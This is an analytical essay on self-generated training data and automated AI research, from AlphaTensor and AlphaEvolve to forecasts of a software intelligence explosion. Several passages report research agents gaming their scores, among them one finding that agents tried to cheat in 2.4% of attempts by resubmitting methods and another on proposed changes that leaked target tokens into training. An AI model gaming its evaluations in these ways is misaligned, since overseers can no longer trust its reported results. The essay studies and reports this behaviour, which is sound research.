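Later work also makes the language model look less important. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past IMO problems, while its deduction engine solved 14 alone and 18 with human-designed hints. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues built a purely symbolic solver, based on an older algebraic method, that solved 21. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random also solves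 25, and that a set of hand-written rules solves 28. On this test, fast deduction and many attempts can apparently replace most of what the model learned from its 100 million theorems.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the previous system. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, attribute the gain to several changes, including a larger training set, a better language model and a deduction engine about 300 times as fast. They also extended the formal language used to state the problems, which raised the share it could express from 66% to 88%. The system therefore solved about 95% of the problems it could express. The problems it could not express included ones about inequalities and three-dimensional figures, and more training data in the existing language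 would not have helped with those.

### Matrix multiplication as a game

AlphaTensor applies AlphaZero's method to a problem in algorithm design, finding ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices normally takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The saving grows with size, because the method can treat a large matrix as a small one whose entries are themselves matrices. Applying it twice reduces the multiplications needed for two 4×4 matrices from 64 to 49.

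*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game. The starting position is a tensor, here a three-dimensional grid of 0s and 1s that records which products of entries go into each entry of the answer. On each move, the player picks three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and subtracts u_i × v_j × w_k from the entry at position (i, j, k). The aim is to reach a grid of zeros in as few moves as possible. Each move corresponds to one multiplication, so a finished game is a working algorithm and its length is the number of multiplications. The rules guarantee that the result is correct, as they do in Go, but a typical position has over a trillion possible moves, so the paper's system, AlphaTensor, searches only a sample of them.

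AlphaTensor learned from its own games and from 5 million artificial examples. Finding the moves that reduce a given grid to zero is very hard, but adding up randomly chosen moves easily produces a grid with a known solution. Training on both sources worked much better than training on either one alone, even though the random grids had different properties from the real targets. Absolute Zero later used the same asymmetry when it ran programs to create problems.

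After about a week of training, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications. The method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so it can't be used on the ordinary numbers in a neural network. In standard arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. Fawzi and colleagues also rewarded it for speed on a particular chip, and it found methods that ran faster than Strassen's on that chip, though they did less well on others.

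AlphaTensor doesn't share AlphaProof's difficulty in finding enough problems, because its targets are just matrix sizes. Its main limitation is that people had to find a way to express the task as a game. They also had to restrict the numbers in each move to a short list, such as the integers from −2 to 2, which could rule out better algorithms.

### Better programs from an unchanged model

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, needs no specially designed game because it searches over ordinary computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a cycle in which a language model rewrites parts of some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. Only correct programs with top scores go back into the database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*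 (2026). The system also keeps different kinds of program so that the search doesn't narrow to variants of one early success.

Google has used AlphaEvolve on the software and hardware behind its own AI. Google DeepMind's May 2025 announcement of the system reported a 23% speed-up in a kernel used to train Gemini (a kernel is a small program for one heavily used calculation on a chip), which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time, so no speed-up of it could have saved more than about 5%. The announcement also reported a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's algorithm needs.

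AlphaEvolve can make these gains without changing the language model's weights, because the prompt for the next round includes better programs. It carries out the generation and selection steps of the four-step cycle behind AlphaZero and STaR, but it need not train. It can therefore improve a kernel, a data-centre schedule or a mathematical construction without producing any data for a successor. Training a new model on the best programs would complete the loop, but that would be a separate experiment. The faster kernel makes Gemini's successors cheaper to train but doesn't give them more data to learn from.

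AlphaEvolve also depends on a score that rewards partial progress. A program that runs 2% faster than its parent can be kept and lead to a better one, whereas a nearly finished proof earns no credit in Lean. AlphaProof gets around this by training on easier variants of a problem, and Bailey and colleagues did so by training a model to write intermediate theorems.

Designing a suitable score can take a lot of human work. AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search is automatic, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using it spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. Many of the requirements became clear only after the experts had seen early results.

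### Open problems in 2026

The most prominent results of 2026 concern open research problems. In May, OpenAI released a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. An unreleased model found it during an evaluation, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That announcement, published in August, presented ten further results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten took about $2,000 worth of tokens. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

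On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include claimed progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to results that OpenAI published. The average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI says it followed one fixed procedure for most of the results (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

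It is too early to know how many of the results are correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean has checked versions of about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), but it cannot establish that a result is new or important. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model to replicate them.

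For the question of self-generated data, the training matters more than the results, but very little about the training is public. OpenAI released compute estimates, the number of problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but not the prompts or the model's name. News coverage gives almost no detail about the training data. The only hint is OpenAI's September statement, reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, that a model had resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". This could mean that OpenAI tested the model partway through training, or that the open problems were part of the training.

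The model probably learned from its own checked answers, since DeepSeek-R1 and many later models have. But the published accounts don't show how much of its ability came from this training, how much from human mathematics and how much from the computation spent on each problem. They also don't show whether models wrote any of the training problems. If the manuscripts are correct, they are therefore strong evidence of what AI can now do in mathematics, but weak evidence about self-generated data.

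The manuscripts could also become training data for a later model. Those results that Lean has checked would be unusually good data, because they go beyond what people had proved and have been reliably verified. People still have to check the other 58%, and they may find it hard. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

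## Which conditions of the successful loops does AI research meet?

Some parts of AI research are almost as easy to check as a proof in Lean. A program can time a piece of training code and confirm that it still gives the right output. Other parts, such as choosing what to study next, have no comparable check. The record of earlier loops suggests six conditions for judging which parts a model could learn from its own attempts:

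- A reliable verifier. Loops that rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer often improved at first and then declined.
- Cheap and fast attempts. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games, and R1-Zero wrote millions of answers.
- Problems at the right difficulty. The supply has to get harder as the model improves.
- An improvement operator. AlphaGo Zero had tree search, and ReST-EM had sampling with a filter.
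- Sustained variety. Without it, a loop can leave blind spots like KataGo's or stop finding new solutions.
- A test that matches the real goal. In ReST, the reward model's scores kept rising after human raters had stopped seeing any improvement.

This list comes from a small number of systems, and strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. AlphaProof had few human-written Lean problems, for example, but a translator supplied 80 million. Five kinds of work compare roughly as follows:

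| Condition | Go | Formal proof | Coding | Optimising training code | Choosing research directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable verifier | Yes, the rules | Yes, a proof checker | Partly, tests miss some faults | Mostly, a timer and correctness tests | No, experts disagree |
| Cheap, fast attempts | Yes | Mostly, though hard proofs need long searches | Mostly, though large programs are slow to test | Yes for small models, no for large ones | No, a project can take months |
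| Problems at the right difficulty | Yes, the opponent improves too | Partly, someone must write the statements | Partly, existing software supplies many | Partly, few targets but room for many small gains | Unclear, difficulty is hard to judge in advance |
| Improvement operator | Yes, tree search | Yes, search and repeated attempts | Yes, repeated attempts and tests | Yes, evolutionary search | Weak, agents notice flaws but rarely fix them |
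| Sustained variety | Mostly, with blind spots | Partly, with deliberate effort | Partly, training often narrows it | Doubtful, ideas converged in one training experiment | Doubtful, agents settle on an approach early |
| Test matches the real goal | Yes, winning | Yes for truth, no for importance | Partly, passing tests is not the whole job | Partly, gains may not carry over to large models | No agreed test |

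### Checking code and checking judgement

Optimising training code comes closest to the games, but even there the check needs careful design. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models how to train a small model, within 25 minutes, to predict text as accurately as possible. Several times during early development, the proposed changes let the small model see the tokens it was supposed to predict, which improves the score without improving the model. The researchers therefore locked the evaluation settings and made the model predict one token at a time in the final test.

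Other researchers are the usual verifier for a research direction. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran in 2014 and repeated in 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

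More reviewers can average out random disagreement, but they can't correct a mistake that nearly all of them share. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many tasks where the results could look compelling to both people and AI agents, yet contain critical errors. A loop that trained on such results would reinforce the errors, as it would with any consistently biased verifier.

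In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues divide the choice of research direction into two problems. The first is judging whether a piece of work succeeded, which better verifiers could help with. The second is deciding what is worth evaluating, which AlphaGo Zero never had to do.

### The cost of 4.9 million experiments

A comparison with AlphaGo Zero, which played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, shows how much the compute needed for each attempt matters. Suppose a research loop has 100,000 GPUs and needs the same number of attempts, but each attempt is an experiment instead of a game.

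If each experiment takes 8 GPU-hours, the total is 39.2 million GPU-hours, or about 16 days on all the GPUs. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1-Zero, this would cost about $78 million. If each experiment takes 10,000 GPU-hours, the total is 49 billion GPU-hours, which would take about 56 years and cost about $98 billion.

Both sizes are realistic. In Si and colleagues' project, each attempt at training the small language model used 8 GPUs for 25 minutes, or about 3.3 GPU-hours. Testing a new method for long reinforcement learning takes far more compute. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours in *Scaling Up RL* and about 100,000 for R1-Zero.

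Extra GPUs can't remove all the delay, because a model has to learn from one batch of attempts before it can produce a better one. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in 196 batches of 25,000. If AI research needed as many batches, and each batch of experiments took a week even with extra GPUs, the run would last almost four years.

### Why research may need fewer attempts

A research loop might need far fewer attempts than the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and had to learn even simple tactics from its own games, whereas a language model has already learned from a great deal of published research. An experiment also provides more information than a win or a loss, because its training curve and error messages can show what went wrong.

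Recent searches have found improvements with only hundreds of attempts. Si and colleagues used an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's, in which language models combined earlier successes and proposed new ideas. After ten rounds of 80 ideas, the best idea cut the time to train a small language model to a fixed standard from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. The search also did clearly better than proposing the same number of ideas independently. But the best human solution took 2.1 minutes, and two of the three language models tested stopped finding improvements early in the search.

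*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic project that built agents to look for ways to train bad behaviour out of a model. The project covered ten behaviours, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Finding the best method for each behaviour took roughly 150 attempts, or about 75 GPU-hours of training.

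However, these searches left the agents' own weights unchanged. Each search found a good solution to one problem, but a loop that trains a better researcher needs examples from many problems. With 7,500 research problems, the number in ReST-EM's maths training set, and 150 attempts at each, the loop would make about 1.1 million attempts, still nearly a quarter of AlphaGo Zero's count. Someone would also have to supply the 7,500 problems and a way to score attempts at each one.

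Predictions could replace some of the experiments. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) suggests training models to predict how well a research idea will work, then using the predictions to filter ideas or as rewards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose something similar for deciding which long experiments to run. Predicting results would take far fewer resources than running the experiments, but the predictor is a learned reward model, so a research model could learn to propose ideas that it overrates.

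### Do small experiments predict large ones?

If small experiments predict the results of large ones well, a loop can run most of its experiments at small scale. For example, it could run 4.9 million experiments of 8 GPU-hours each and repeat only the best 100 at 10,000 GPU-hours each. The large experiments would add only 10 hours to the 16 days needed for the small ones. If small experiments predict poorly, the loop has to run many more large ones, and the estimated time moves back towards decades.

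The evidence that small-scale results hold at larger scale is mixed. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a long training run from the first half, but this extrapolated over only a doubling of compute. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that their agents' best methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones used in the search. The search models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, so even the larger models tested were much smaller than the largest models.

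Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a less encouraging case. Agents based on Claude, the company's AI model, studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The project measured results on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

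Some problems may not show up in small experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect certain harmful behaviours to appear only when an AI agent works for days, so observing them reliably would take many long runs. They think progress on these behaviours could be slower than on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Research tasks with a fixed target

AI systems have improved quickly on research tasks that have a clear score. Anthropic tests each Claude model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

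Anthropic warns that these are not real-world training speed-ups, because the size of the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved. But the test is the same for each model, so the rise from 3 to 52 shows a large increase in ability at this task.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also compared their agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, whom they asked to spend up to eight hours each on a proposed method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven behaviours the researchers had worked on. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the researchers could not.

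The best of 150 noisy scores is also probably partly due to luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would score about 5 points above its true performance. However, the top method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

The researchers had designed the score carefully to get this result. For each benchmark, they calculated

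(trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so the total fell to zero if any one of them failed to improve. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, their gains did not generalise. The agents also tried to cheat in 2.4% of attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

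In another experiment, one model wrote training data for a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 over about 60 hours. After training with the best solution, which used only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

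This is close to a model producing its successor's training data, but there was only one generation, and the data improved the successor's behaviour rather than its research ability. The same kind of audit both guided the search and measured its success, so the 65% may be somewhat inflated.

### Research questions without a fixed target

To test agents on open-ended research, Kirgis and colleagues gave them the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model have changed in kind. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and GPUs for experiments for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

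The agents surveyed the literature, fixed problems with their GPUs and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests on handpicked or artificial data, and both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, showed nearly all the same weaknesses when it attempted one of the questions.

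An AI reviewer of the agents' drafts noticed many of the flaws that the authors later raised. It never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, yet the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether this reviewer can recognise good research or rejects everything.

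Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

Anthropic's data suggest that AI models' research judgement is improving, though from a low level. The company collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, then asked various Claude models what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

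### Has Anthropic's research sped up?

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing 4 times as much with the company's latest model as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In July, the company had judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers.

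Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

AI can lead a large share of the work while overall speed rises only modestly, because the slowest steps limit the whole process. When Claude began to write most of Anthropic's code, for example, human review became a bottleneck. Experiments also still take computing time, however quickly an agent sets them up.

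### Training a model on its own research results

All these results measure what AI systems can do, but they do not show whether training on self-generated data gave them that ability. Claude learned from a great deal of human text and code, and none of the tests separates the effects of that material from those of training on Claude's own attempts. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that AI companies do not systematically report how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas, and that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

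Si and colleagues tested a loop directly. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to propose better ideas for training other models. Another system turned each idea into code and ran the experiment, and the result became the reward. For the task of training a small language model, each batch tested 128 ideas on 1,024 GPUs, with 8 GPUs per idea, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026).

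Training improved the average idea but not the best one. The model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement, and its reasoning became much shorter. One likely cause is that an idea earned no reward if its code failed to run. Suppose an ambitious idea fails to run half the time and otherwise scores 60%, so it averages 30%. A minor adjustment always runs and scores 50%. Training to raise the average reward favours the minor adjustment, although a researcher would rather have the idea that can reach 60%.

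In this experiment, the verifier worked and the attempts required fairly few resources, but the ideas became less varied and the reward did not match the real goal, because a discovery depends on the best idea in a batch rather than the average one. This is only one experiment with a fairly small model, and a reward for the best results might work better. Still, it is evidence that automatically checkable results are not enough to produce a better researcher.

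### Does training on maths and code carry over?

A loop would not have to train models on research itself if skills learned from maths and code carried over to research judgement. There is little evidence that they do, and most of it is indirect.

Skills can carry over between fields where answers can be checked reliably. Absolute Zero's training on code also improved its models' maths, though perhaps mostly through sharpening, which makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. Skills that are harder to check have improved less consistently. R1-Zero, for example, excelled at competition maths but was poor at following instructions.

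AI agents show a similar gap between engineering and research. Kirgis and colleagues found that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 could build and release an iPhone app by itself, but a similar set-up later failed to produce a publishable paper. They also cite an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times without improving, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned.

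In the same project's trial runs with Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off, the agents only skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. If Claude learned to reason largely from problems with checkable answers, as R1-Zero did, this is one sign that some of that training transferred to open-ended work. But the agents had the same main weaknesses with and without reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues think more reasoning might improve the results further, while more time or computing resources probably would not.

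## What do forecasters of an intelligence explosion infer from these precedents?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothesised runaway in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. Forecasters who expect one have to explain where the training data would come from, and self-play supplies part of their answer. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

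1. Loops with a reliable verifier have produced better data than people could supply.
2. AI companies can check enough of AI research to run such loops on it.
3. What AI systems learn there carries over to the rest of research, or helps them design a learning algorithm that needs much less data.
4. A lack of human data will therefore not stop a software intelligence explosion.

### Who defends which premise

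Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relied mainly on the first premise in 2024. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, divides AlphaGo's training into two steps. AlphaGo first imitated expert games, then played millions of games against itself and became superhuman. Aschenbrenner thought language models still lacked an equivalent of the second step, and that finding one was key to overcoming the shortage of data. He guessed that AI companies would succeed but saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind R1-Zero, has since provided something like the second step for problems with checkable answers.

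David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make a broader prediction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from experience. They think the knowledge that models can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). Physics World reports that Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI the knowledge people already have does not settle how it can learn to solve problems for itself. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, trains AI without any human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital.

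Silver and Sutton use "experience" to mean continuing interaction with an environment. The Decoder calls this experience limitless, unlike human text. But an agent that learns from the physical world has to wait for the results of its actions, so the data may arrive slowly.

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, a fictional company uses generated data alongside human data. By January 2027, the company filters large amounts of generated data for quality and pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. It also trains its model on a growing set of games, coding challenges and research tasks. Every day, the model learns from data that the previous day's version produced.

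The scenario also draws on iterated distillation and amplification, which is essentially expert iteration. Amplification slowly produces better answers, and distillation trains a faster model to copy them. The essay *Planning in LLMs* compares the method to AlphaGo Zero.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, defends the whole argument but limits its conclusion to the period after AI can do AI research about as well as people. He thinks data shortages could significantly delay AI in reaching that point.

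### Why Go could supply its own data

The first premise is well established for Go, but critics disagree about what it implies in other domains. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a training loop needs a standard that stays fixed while the model changes, such as the rules of a game or a trusted speed test for code.

A reader's reply to *Planning in LLMs* adds that in Go, unlike in the outside world, more computation means more data. According to *Self-Play By Analogy*, a language model talking to itself is like an isolated community that develops its own dialect because nothing keeps its speech close to everyone else's.

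Davidson expects data above the human level to come from tasks that people can set and check but not solve, and from demonstrations that AI produces by thinking for much longer than usual. His argument therefore doesn't depend on AI learning from its own unfiltered output. Formal mathematics is a good precedent for the first source. The second is less certain, because without a check nobody can be sure that longer thinking has led to better answers.

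### Tacit knowledge and scarce experts

Objections to the second premise concern AI research itself. Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher, thinks much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run. He told Transformer that even if every employee at the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, collecting enough data to begin would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. He expects many such delays to stretch an AI takeoff by several years.

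Chip-making is a poor test of a *software* intelligence explosion, which by definition uses existing hardware. But Reed also lists skills that are part of software research, including designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research projects and running huge computing clusters. People learn these skills largely by doing them.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies. He says a shortage of experts limits this work. To train models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads, his company needs the few people who are very good at such attacks. He also told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods, and that expanding too quickly will "just produce slop".

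Davidson replies that AI companies have an unusual advantage when they automate their own work. They can see where a model fails at AI research, write tests for that weakness and build practice tasks for it. Their own experts can help until AI surpasses them. Davidson also expects that "the market economy will find a way," and the companies can pay for a great deal of data. They already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer, and data generation uses about 20% of their computing by some guesses.

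Companies can buy more demonstrations and tests, but these don't give them a reliable way to check research taste, which even expert reviewers often disagree about. Davidson accepts that there is little data showing good research taste. He thinks companies may have to construct data for most parts of AI research if skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to generalise poorly. He and Reed therefore disagree more about how long this problem would take to solve than about whether it exists.

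There is also a risk that AI will improve only the parts of research that are easy to check. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help more with making trained models run efficiently than with designing new architectures, because the results are cheaper to verify. They call the likely result a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes whose computing costs add up. Overall efficiency A then depends on the efficiency of each process:

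1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two processes cost the same at first and AI makes the second ten times as efficient, the total cost falls by 45%. Even if AI made the second free, the total would fall by only half. A loop that works perfectly on the checkable part of research could still run out of useful things to improve.

### Learning to drive in 20 hours

Davidson defends the third premise by arguing that learning procedures transfer between fields even when trained networks don't, as AlphaZero's training procedure did between chess and Go. He adds that the transformer, a network design created for text, also works for images and sound, and that people can learn string theory with an ability that evolved for hunting. AI companies could also test for transfer deliberately, for example by developing a learning method on coding and maths, then trying it on accounting software or *World of Warcraft*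 and revising it until it worked on both.

These examples are good evidence that learning algorithms can transfer. But people invented AlphaZero's procedure and the transformer, and evolution produced the human brain. Self-play improved AlphaZero's network but not the method that trained it, so AlphaZero's success doesn't show that a loop can discover a better learning algorithm. Reed thinks an automated researcher would be less good at inventing new paradigms.

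The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects that AI will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations for every skill, Transformer reports. Davidson replies that people learn with far less. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more. Language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes, according to a footnote in the Forethought newsletter version of the essay.

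If AI learned as efficiently as people do, companies could collect the data it needed fairly quickly. Davidson calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience of a job. Collecting enough data would be harder in fields with only a few top experts, such as McIntyre's.

The human example proves that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers will quickly find out how to achieve it. The 20 hours also leave out the years a teenager has spent learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, using a brain shaped by evolution. Davidson is unsure how much more efficient language models have become at learning from scratch, so there is no clear trend to extrapolate. He therefore mentions other routes, including better generated data, entirely new methods, and models that learn during a task without changing their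 weights.

An intelligence explosion might produce a much better learning algorithm, but AI would need the skills to start the explosion before that algorithm existed. Davidson answers that AI could match human researchers without being good at everything they do. It might learn inefficiently but make up for it with speed, knowledge and millions of copies. This is plausible, but it again relies on today's methods, which need a lot of data, to get AI to the point where an explosion could start.

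### What self-driving cars show

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of a rapid takeoff, use self-driving cars as a counterexample to AlphaZero. According to Transformer's summary of their case, self-driving developed along a similar path but took decades instead of hours, because safety and other practical problems slowed each round of learning.

Developers have to improve a self-driving car a good deal before they can let it drive freely and learn from the results, because a bad decision on the road can kill someone, while a bad move in Go wastes only a fraction of a second. Simulators help, but they have to include the strange situations that matter most, which developers may discover only on real roads. Sceptics see a similar circularity in generated data in general, since they think a model that doesn't understand a messy environment can't produce realistic data about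 it.

AI research falls between these cases. A failed training experiment rarely endangers anyone, and a company can run thousands at once, so AI research doesn't face the main constraint on cars. But a large experiment can take weeks, and some problems appear only in long runs or large models. The comparison with cars is therefore weak for small coding experiments and stronger for research that depends on slow or expensive feedback. It is strongest for the jobs that AI would have to learn after a software explosion, many of which involve the physical world.

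### A fixed delay or a growing one?

Davidson expects two data problems during an intelligence explosion. One is getting past the human-quality ceiling, the level of the best human data. The other, which he calls the "paradigm tax", is the lack of training data about a new paradigm. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations, tutorials and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a single paper won't be enough to teach a model that learns inefficiently. AI would have to generate many varied examples itself.

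That is a self-generated data loop, but unlike a self-play game of Go, a tutorial has no winner. The real check is whether a model trained on the tutorial gets better at using the new technique, which takes another training run to find out. Davidson also notes that models often learn less well from generated data alone than from a mixture that includes human data.

Davidson argues that both data problems would slow an explosion without stopping its acceleration. Suppose it would otherwise take four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step 50% longer, the steps take six months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

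The argument depends on the delay being about the same at each step. Let k be the length of each step as a fraction of the previous one when data are not a problem, and let h be the factor by which the delay from data problems grows between steps. Progress accelerates only if

k × h < 1

In Davidson's example, k is 0.25 and h is 1. Even if h rose to 1.5, progress would still accelerate, because k × h would be 0.375, which is less than 1. But if k were 0.8, meaning each step would otherwise take 80% as long as the last, the same h would make the product 1.2, and each step would take longer than the one before.

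Earlier loops give some reason to think h could be above 1. Song and colleagues found that a fixed verifier became less useful as the model it checked improved, and AlphaProof eventually solved nearly all of its 80 million training problems. In an explosion, though, AI might improve the verifiers and write harder problems, which would keep h lower. Davidson adds that if data have already been getting harder to improve as they approach the human level, past trends already reflect some of the slowdown. Passing that ceiling might then make progress faster than those trends suggest.

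### Where the forecasting models put data

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often have no separate term for data. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to more compute and half to better algorithms. Davidson's rough estimate in Forethought's newsletter uses cognitive labour and compute. If AI multiplies this labour by 10 and labour accounts for half of research progress, software improves about 3 times as fast (10^0.5). *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also focuses on these two inputs, and examines whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

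Forecasters are partly justified in leaving out data quantity. Software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, so a forecast that extrapolates it doesn't assume that datasets keep growing. But better data also make training more efficient. Davidson acknowledges that a large part of what forecasters, himself included, call "algorithmic progress" may come from better data. If data quality becomes harder to improve, those forecasts are too aggressive.

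Some data problems may also be counted as compute bottlenecks. Certain algorithms work best when models train on more compute and more data together. Davidson says that if holding training compute constant halved the pace of progress, the slowdown could plausibly block a software explosion. He counts it as a compute bottleneck because compute stays fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues treat data more explicitly, but not in every version of their model:

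| Forecast or model | How it treats data |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | No separate component |
| Forethought's rough estimate | No separate term, with data quality partly included in software progress |
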